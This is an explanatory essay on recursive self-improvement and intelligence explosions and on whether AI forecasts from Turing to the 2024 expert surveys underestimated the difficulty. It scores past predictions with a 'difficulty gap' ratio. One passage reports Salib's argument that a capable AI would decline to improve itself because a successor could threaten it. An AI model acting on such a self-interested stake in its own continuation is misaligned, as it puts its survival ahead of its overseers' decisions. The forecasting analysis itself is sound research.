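# How hard it is to build software that improves itself, and whether people underestimate it

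## What the claim says and how a gap in difficulty can be measured

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements to AI make the next improvements easier or faster to find. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, where each round of improvement comes faster than the last for many rounds. Sceptics have long argued that building an AI able to improve its own design is much harder than people assume, and they point to seventy years of missed AI forecasts. Their claim compares how hard people think the task is with how hard it actually is. Testing it requires defining the task, specifying whose estimates are meant, and finding a way to score estimates of something that has not happened yet.

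### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

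In Good's argument, the explosion starts only once a machine can beat everyone at everything. Most people who make the argument today require only a machine that is good at AI research. A machine that can design one better machine is not enough for an explosion, because the second machine must design a third, and so on, and the gains must not dwindle along the way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that Good left this repetition implicit. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, supplies the premise that the gains do not dwindle. His "proportionality thesis", as Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, is that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

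"The machine designs a better machine" can describe both steady and shrinking gains, but the total improvement differs greatly. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, fifty generations multiply capability by about 117. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one (5%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

### One program rewriting itself, or AI doing AI research

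Decades after Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, proposed a specific design. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would use the intelligence gained from each redesign to redesign itself again, and stop only when it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to build nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent as his default scenario.

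This is the narrow sense of recursive self-improvement, in which one program edits itself. It made more sense at the time than it may now. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, recall that in 2003 deep learning (training large neural networks on data) did not work, and nothing else worked very well either. A reasonable guess was that researchers would have to understand intelligence to make progress, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program and let it do the rest. Deep learning then produced capable systems without that understanding. Soares and Bensinger grant that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess, but say the important conclusion was always the more general one, that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly surpass people. A commenter on their essay objected that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had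 intended to build a seed AI. The objection matters for judging whether people underestimated the difficulty, because a plan to build a seed AI implies an estimate of how hard it is that can be checked, while using seed AI only as an illustration does not.

In the broad sense, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. This sense fits current technology better, because a neural network's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set during training, and very little in code that anyone could edit. Ord uses the term about as broadly as possible, including cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where an AI builds an entirely new system, and cases where the gains "quickly fizzle out". Yampolskiy was stricter. He called a mixed team of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, and thought that human scientists using ever better software tools did not really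 count as self-improvement, since the scientists themselves stayed the same.

Whether self-improving software already exists can depend on which sense of "self-improving" is meant. Yampolskiy knew of no working recursively self-improving software in 2015. Ord lists minor examples of AI partly automating AI research, the earliest of them a 2016 project in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. So "nobody has ever done it" and "it has already started" can both be true, and a good deal of the public argument seems to be between people using the term in different senses.

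Under the broad sense, nearly any useful coding tool starts to qualify. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, and Yampolskiy had the same worry about a program that replaces most of its own code. Yampolskiy's filter helps by distinguishing improvement from becoming better at improving. Buying more memory only improves a system, whereas inventing a faster kind of memory might also make it better at improving. The broad sense with this filter applied is the one that matters for the difficulty question today.

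### Two difficulties that people run together

Building software that keeps improving itself involves two problems. The first is to build a system that can do AI research unaided, which means picking the questions, running the experiments and judging the results. The second is to keep the improvement going. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall separates the two in *Self-improving AI* (2007). He supposes that people manage to build a machine equal to a human. By assumption, that machine could build another machine equal to itself, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine could go on to build better ones without limit. Hall calls the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit "universality", and he leaves open whether humans have it.

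Yampolskiy describes a case that shows the second problem on its own, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed is run on itself. To use illustrative figures, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The program improves itself without human help and ends up roughly a quarter faster than it began. For a long time many specialists thought every such attempt would end this way. Hall reports that, after decades of learning programs that stopped improving, AI and cognitive science researchers had come to call the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy".

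Hall himself reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that solving the first difficulty would also solve the second. Individual scientists have limited memories and short lives, but the scientific community as a whole has no obvious limit to what it can learn. Anyone who can build one machine with human-level intelligence can build enough of them to emulate that community. The argument's weak point is that science has kept progressing partly by adding people and money. Whether a community of machines would speed up or slow down depends on the returns to research, meaning how strongly research effort raises progress compared with how fast new improvements get harder to find.

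The two difficulties may also interact. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought there was a critical size below which the process of machines building machines degenerates and above which it can become explosive. Nobody knows where such a threshold would lie for AI research. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. If the threshold is above human level, a machine that matches human researchers would not be enough to start an explosive process.

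A person can therefore be right about one difficulty and badly wrong about the other, and a single combined date hides this. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 allows 20 years for the unaided AI researcher, then one year for the loop to deliver a decade's worth of ordinary progress, but the first part takes 40 years and the second takes ten. The forecaster was off by a factor of 2 on the first part and 10 on the second, where the loop produced no speed-up. Yet the combined forecast was 21 years against an actual 50, an error of only about a factor of 2.4.

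Whether an AI would want to improve itself is a separate question from how hard it would be. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because a more capable successor could threaten them just as it could threaten people.

### What the loop runs on

Research effort is the work that people or AI systems do to find better AI methods. Software progress is improvement in AI from better methods, with the amount of computing held fixed. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them.

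The three connect in a way that has no parallel for human researchers. Ord, following recent economic models, writes the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. If a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, and someone finds a method that halves the compute each copy needs, the company can run 20,000 copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next such method. No copy has become cleverer, which is why Ord says that such models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and do not model the intelligence explosion proper.

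The time horizon is a common measure of how close AI systems are to working unaided. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it may still fail at some ten-minute tasks. The time horizon is relevant to the first difficulty but has little to do with the second.

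### The difficulty gap

The difficulty gap is the ratio of the effort or time a goal actually takes to the effort or time people estimated for it:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{estimated}}$$

If someone estimates 20 years and the goal takes 60, the gap is 60 divided by 20, or 3. A gap of 1 means the estimate was right, and a gap below 1 means the goal was easier than expected. A ratio works better than a difference because being 40 years late is a large error on a 20-year estimate (a gap of 3) but a small one on a 200-year estimate (a gap of 1.2).

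The size of the gap can depend on whether it is measured in time or effort. Suppose the 20-year estimate assumed a steady 100 researchers, or 2,000 researcher-years. The work actually takes 60 years, with 100 researchers for the first 20 years, 200 for the next 20 and 400 for the last 20, which comes to 14,000 researcher-years. The gap is then 3 in time and 7 in effort. Most AI forecasts are dates, but a few early estimates concerned effort, and these can't be checked by elapsed time alone. Hall recounts that in 1950 Turing estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years, or 3,000 worker-years, might write an intelligent program by hand.

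### Bias, spread and forecasts still waiting for an answer

Forecasters can be wrong in a consistent direction, which is bias, or wrong by a lot in both directions, which is spread. If four forecasts have gaps of 2, 3, 3 and 4.5, their typical gap (the geometric mean, which suits ratios) is 3. These forecasters are biased towards optimism, and one can correct the next forecast from the same group by tripling it. If the gaps are instead 1/4, 1/3, 3 and 4, each forecast is at least as wrong as most in the first group, but the typical gap is exactly 1. Since there is no bias to correct, the only sensible response is to trust any single date less.

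The claim that self-improving software is harder to build than people assume is a claim about bias, meaning that people tend to underestimate the difficulty. Evidence that AI forecasts are unreliable does not by itself support it, because the goal could arrive earlier than predicted as well as later.

If the predicted event has not happened yet, we can only calculate a lower bound on the gap. In a passage that Vernor Vinge later reproduced in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That allowed at most 35 years or so from 1965. As of 2026, 61 years have passed, and no machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. So the gap is at least 61/35, or about 1.7. It could turn out to be 1.8 or 10, and we can't tell which from Good's forecast. A forecast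 of "more probable than not" also allows for being wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence about the forecaster. If a forecast's date is still in the future, the lower bound is below 1, and we can't use it to judge whether the forecaster was too optimistic.

This affects how to read the seventy years of failed forecasts. Until a goal is achieved, the only forecasts anyone can mark as wrong are the ones that came too early. Suppose that in 1980 a group of forecasters gave estimates evenly spread between 20 and 100 years, and that the goal will arrive in 2040, after 60 years. The group has no bias, because its middle estimate is exactly right. But by 2026 about a third of the forecasts have failed, all by being too early, so the record looks like pure over-optimism.

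The record is still useful if we count failed forecasts as a share of all forecasts, including those whose dates haven't yet passed. If nine in ten forecasters from 1980 had named dates before 2026, the bias would be clear without waiting for the outcome. A list of famous failures can't show this because it leaves out the forecasts that are still pending.

### Whose estimate?

Whether self-improving software is harder to build than "commonly assumed" depends on whose assumption is meant, and people have assumed different things. According to Hall, the view that unbounded self-improvement is a fallacy had a fairly strong following among specialists in 2007. The goal can hardly turn out harder than they assumed. Soares and Bensinger describe similar doubts around 2008. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expected computing to keep improving at its familiar pace even after AI could contribute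 to AI research. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that superintelligences could outstrip the rest of humanity. Only a small group expected a fast explosion, while most people either ignored the topic, thought AI could not rise very far, or thought that even if it did, growth would carry on much as usual.

By 2026 the balance had shifted, at least among people close to the industry. Ord writes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of building its successor. Salvaggio, a sceptic, quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November 2026 that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research were "a couple of months away", and that this would lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The prediction has one part for each of the two difficulties. Salvaggio doubts it because the recent gains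 are strongest on tasks a computer can mark automatically, such as code, and he sees no reason to assume that the other abilities research needs have kept pace. Surveys of AI researchers are another baseline, but they report the middle of a wide range of answers, and their questions are usually about machines matching people across many kinds of work, not about automating AI research.

Whether an outcome shows that people underestimated the difficulty depends on which of these baselines is used. Suppose an AI system first matches the best human AI researchers five years after Patel's prediction. His gap would be about 30. Someone who had said ten years would have a gap of 0.5, and would have overestimated the difficulty. For very short estimates, the error in years is more informative than the ratio. With a two-month estimate, a delay of one year already gives a gap of 7, though most people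 would consider a forecast that was off by a year good for this kind of technology.

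## Forecasts of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2015 and how they turned out

People have been predicting when machines will become intelligent for about as long as there have been computers. The forecasts that sceptics like to quote come mostly from a small group of AI's founders in the 1950s and 1960s. Several of these forecasts are less clear-cut in context than they appear when quoted.

### The founders' estimates

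Turing (1950) worked out the effort from the length of the program. His paper introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. At his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working for fifty years would write

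$$1{,}000 \times 60 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion digits,}$$

which is about enough to fill the store. The sum allows for writing the program out and leaves no time for discovering what to write. Turing himself added the condition that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

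Nobody tried the sixty-person plan, so we can't compute a gap for it. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. No program could do this by 2000. Chatbots built on large language models reached roughly that standard in the mid-2020s, about 75 years after the forecast instead of 50, which is a gap of about 1.5.

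In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men for two months and expected "a significant advance" on one or more problems, among them language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They gave no date for human-level AI, although the proposal is easy to misread as promising it in one summer. "Significant advance" is too vague to score. John McCarthy later admitted that the summer had disappointed him. His explanation at a 2006 conference was that "AI is harder than we thought", according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy that traced many forecasts to their original texts.

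Herbert Simon, another of the field's pioneers, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 40 years after the talk, so the gap is 4. In 1960 Simon made a more famous forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs people are relatively best at, so people could keep it even if machines could do every job. Read literally, the forecast has a gap of at least 3.3.

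Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, the gap is a factor of about 2 or more. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied having said it. A researcher who had helped Darrach with the article said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also gets Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser adds that we can't be sure what Minsky believed in 1970, because the more cautious views he later claimed to have held appear in print only from 1981.

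I. J. Good's forecasts were unusual because they concerned machines that design better machines. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, provided that anyone built one within a century. In Good (1962), researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then scale it up to that of a baby, educate it, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. An explosive development in science would follow. Good's date for this was 1978 (quoted in Muehlhauser), and he estimated the cost at about $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

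### Caution in the 1970s

In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he thought it would take five to 500 years. He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His forecast had changed a lot if the roboticist Hans Moravec was right that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

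Other researchers had become cautious earlier. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of the 63 who estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, none chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty, according to the counts in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*. The median was therefore fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, of thirty to forty years. She also warns that the poll offered only five options, so someone who expected it to take 35 years may have chosen fifty.

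The table gives the gap for each forecast with a usable date. "At least" marks a goal that nobody had reached by October 2026, counting AI as human-level only if it matches people at every kind of work. If the best current systems already qualify as human-level, those lower bounds are roughly the actual gaps.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: imitation game | 50 | about 1.5 |
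| Simon, 1957: chess champion | 10 | 4 |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain | 20 | at least 3.3 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | 20 | at least 3.3 |
| Good, 1962: explosion in science | 16 | at least 4 |
| McCarthy, 1963 (Moravec's account): fully intelligent machine | 10 | at least 6.3 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | about 30 | about 2 or more |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it): average human intelligence | 8 | at least 7 |
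| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 24 | at least 2.3 |
| Michie's poll, 1972: median answer | 50 | at least 1.08 |

The two largest gaps rest on second-hand reports, one of which the speaker disowned. Without them, the founders' forecasts of general machine intelligence still have large gaps, of at least 2 to 4. The poll was much more accurate. By 2026, 37 of its 63 answers (59%) had failed, not far from the half expected if the median had been exactly right. Even if human-level AI does not arrive until 2050, the median respondent's gap will be only about 1.6.

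### The study of 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace famous quotations with a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer from a survey. If a forecaster had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

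The rule for reducing a range to a single date matters a good deal when a forecast is vague. In 1977, McCarthy predicted "five to 500 years." The midpoint of that range is 2229, while the geometric mean is 50 years, or 2027.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The predictions also clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, a range that contained 21 of the 62 they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 had much the same distribution. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

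"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else and that every predicted date should carry much more uncertainty. The resemblance between failed forecasts and those still pending is weak support for this, since a 20-year forecast made in 2005 could not have failed by 2012.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. One of the methods listed was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts relying on unexplained intuition and non-experts relying on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Darrach, the *Life*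 journalist, was counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a miscommunication about what the data meant.

Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, which Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had defined by the work they did. AGI researchers are those who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence. The last column gives the median date forecast since 2000, from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection.

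| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted over 75 years | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are small (six futurists and six others since 2000), but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they knew more or because optimists choose that work, and the data can't separate the two. The forecasts still clustered after the correction, though more loosely. Armstrong found that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

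AI Impacts removed many entries when it cleaned the data: duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added some forecasts, and ended with 65. By comparison, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, of varying quality.

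### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The dataset contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate for the brain. A second boom in the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' rules for narrow commercial tasks. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, when they were worried that expectations had risen too high.

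For about two decades of the period, experts were not promising human-level AI in twenty years, contrary to the popular belief that they have done so every year since Dartmouth. Public caution is not always sincere, though. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 meeting of ten machine-intelligence researchers at Lake Como and argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate about how their work would affect society.

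Some researchers remained sceptical even at the peak of optimism. In a 1961 discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his sceptical picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky added that an IBM 704, one of the large computers of the day, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) Pierce was unmoved and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, also expected slow progress. Muehlhauser thinks that someone who had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, but he calls this a guess because he already knew the outcome.

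He also found that most early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would reach human-level AI. Sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write down a date, in which case the surviving forecasts overstate how optimistic the field was.

### Why the founders were wrong

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long your own project will take, even when you know that similar projects ran late. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research from 1994 showing that people often estimate projects well when they are not directly involved. This fits the founders, who were forecasting their own research programme. Turing's estimate likewise assumed that none of the work would end up in the wastepaper basket, though he at least stated that assumption.

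The planning fallacy best explains overoptimistic forecasts when the remaining steps are known. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes labour and money, from "insight", which takes an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because insights don't follow a schedule. In McCarthy's estimate, the 1.7 Einsteins are insight and the 0.3 of a Manhattan Project is grind. Missing insights mostly make forecasts more scattered, since the idea could come next year or next century, while the planning fallacy makes them too early. AI forecasters also get almost no feedback on their earlier predictions, and people rarely become skilled at a judgement without feedback.

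Another error is to treat success on a simple version of a problem as the first part of solving the whole. This is called the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the critic most associated with pointing it out. It is easiest to see in programs that search through possible moves. If a program has ten options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible sequences and a ten-step problem has ten billion. A program that solves the three-step problem in a second by trying every sequence would need about four months for the ten-step problem. Solving the shorter problem is progress, but it is little evidence of how much work remains.

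Chess is an even clearer example of the fallacy. Some early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence. Simon's chess forecast came true 30 years late with Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess.

Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, so his argument does not automatically apply to later methods. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged that the Dartmouth experts should by all reasonable measures have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, an outside critic, but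 that the reverse happened.

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the finding that tasks people find hard, such as algebra or chess, were easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as seeing or walking across a room. Someone who judges tasks by how hard they are for people will see a computer prove theorems and conclude that most of the work is done.

Some early researchers already recognised which abilities would be hard to build. Shannon said in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations and bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and Simon expected rough manual work to remain a human strength. Good went further and thought most of the difficulty lay in matching a lizard's intelligence, with only a small extra step from a baby to Newton. He still forecast machine intelligence for 1978, so recognising the hard parts did not enable him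 to predict how long they would take.

### Whether the old errors apply to new forecasts

Tripling today's forecasts to correct for the founders' optimism works only if today's forecasters err in the same way. They might in some respects, since employees of AI companies are also forecasting their own projects, and strong results on tasks that a computer can mark could lead them to the same first-step inference. But the respondents to Michie's poll also worked in or near the field, only a few years after Minsky's 1967 forecast, and a correction factor based on their median would so far be 1.08. The size of the correction therefore depends almost entirely on which earlier forecasters are used for comparison.

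The founders' forecasts are also less independent than they seem. AI Impacts found that the six earliest forecasts in its dataset all gave a time shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. That figure is one half to the sixth power, which assumes that the six were independent. But McCarthy and Minsky wrote the Dartmouth proposal together, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his optimism. If the six forecasts amount to three independent opinions, the chance rises to 12.5%. Later forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012.

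Any collection of public statements looks more optimistic than the field it came from, because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them and journalists are more likely to repeat them. AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. The same bias applies equally to quotations from 2026, which is a reason to prefer surveys in any period.

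The sceptic's best evidence is perhaps AI Impacts' finding that forecasts from before and after 2000 put machine intelligence about equally far ahead, as if people were choosing a comfortable distance whatever the state of the technology. Forecasts of "twenty years" made in 1960, 1980 and 2000 would by now be too short by factors of at least 3.3, 2.3 and 1.3. Those errors show bias, but a forecaster who always says twenty years will also be right once. Such a forecast contains little information, so it is a poor basis for saying how much longer the work will take.

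Finally, almost all of these forecasts were about human-level AI, not software that improves itself. An AI that does AI research needs no physical skills, so it could arrive well before a machine that matches people at everything. In that case the gaps in the table would overstate how long it takes to overcome the first difficulty, building an unaided AI researcher. There are almost no forecasts about the second difficulty, keeping the improvement going. Turing thought that programs which modify themselves to work better were a possibility of the near future, and the Dartmouth proposal listed self-improvement as a topic worth study, but neither said how far the process would go. Good did, and he allowed no extra time for it. His forecast can't be tested yet because nobody has built the machine he had in mind.

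## Forecasts since 2016 and the errors they made

Forecasts from the last decade are easier to judge than those of AI's founders. AI researchers have answered the same survey questions every few years since 2016, and some forecasters now predict the best score on a specific test by a specific date. Most of the long-range forecasts are for dates decades away, so nobody can check them yet, but the changes from one survey to the next are informative. Many of the short-range forecasts can already be checked, and some predicted too much progress while others predicted too little.

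### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The questions barely changed over the first three waves, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers answered the latest wave in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The dates below come from a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

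| Survey | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In older forecasts, machine intelligence was about equally far away whether the forecast was made before or after 2000. But in these surveys, the expected wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, because eight years passed and the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

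All three revisions moved the date earlier. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be about as likely to move their date later as earlier, because anyone who expects to name an earlier date next year has a reason to name it now. The revisions are therefore evidence that researchers had been underestimating progress, but the evidence is weak. Most of the change (12 years) came between the survey that closed in August 2022 and the one that ran in October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two, and one big surprise doesn't establish that researchers regularly underestimate progress. The sample also changed, from researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences in the 2022 survey to those from six publication venues in the 2024 survey.

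The wording of the question has affected forecasts more than eight years of news. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 wave, in which AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The 50% year was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. In the 2024 wave it was 2098, still 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. The two dates ought to be close, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. AI Impacts says it is unclear why they are so far apart. A sceptic who says that AI is harder than researchers assume could therefore mean that it will take more than 18 years or more than 74.

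In 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supplied the addresses. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the dates forecast in the survey are later than those the field as a whole would give.

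Like most of the older forecasts, these dates are for a broader goal than automating AI research. The 2023 survey also included narrower milestones. For example, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it without help, which is a small part of an AI researcher's work.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll that asked about self-improvement directly. It surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account. The poll concerned systems that help to create a better version of themselves, which can then carry on with little human involvement. About 26% of the researchers said that this already exists, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Even if the sample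 were random, the 26% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The quarter who think it exists and the third who think it is years away probably also have different things in mind.

### Predictions of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at forecasting). In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score by an AI system on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a standard test made up of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

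The miss is smaller than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The record is the best score among several models, so luck is more likely to have raised it than that figure suggests. But in a September 2025 paper, the institute had already found that subject experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three older benchmarks.

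Another group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, twelve years before the date in AI Impacts' survey from about the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the outcomes.

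| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
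| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The reasons forecasters gave suggest that the Cybench forecast was wrong because some of them judged how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend in scores, and others expected AI companies to avoid reporting that their models were good at hacking. Epoch AI had run many models on SWE-Bench Verified, and 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of them. The forecast was slightly higher, at 88%.

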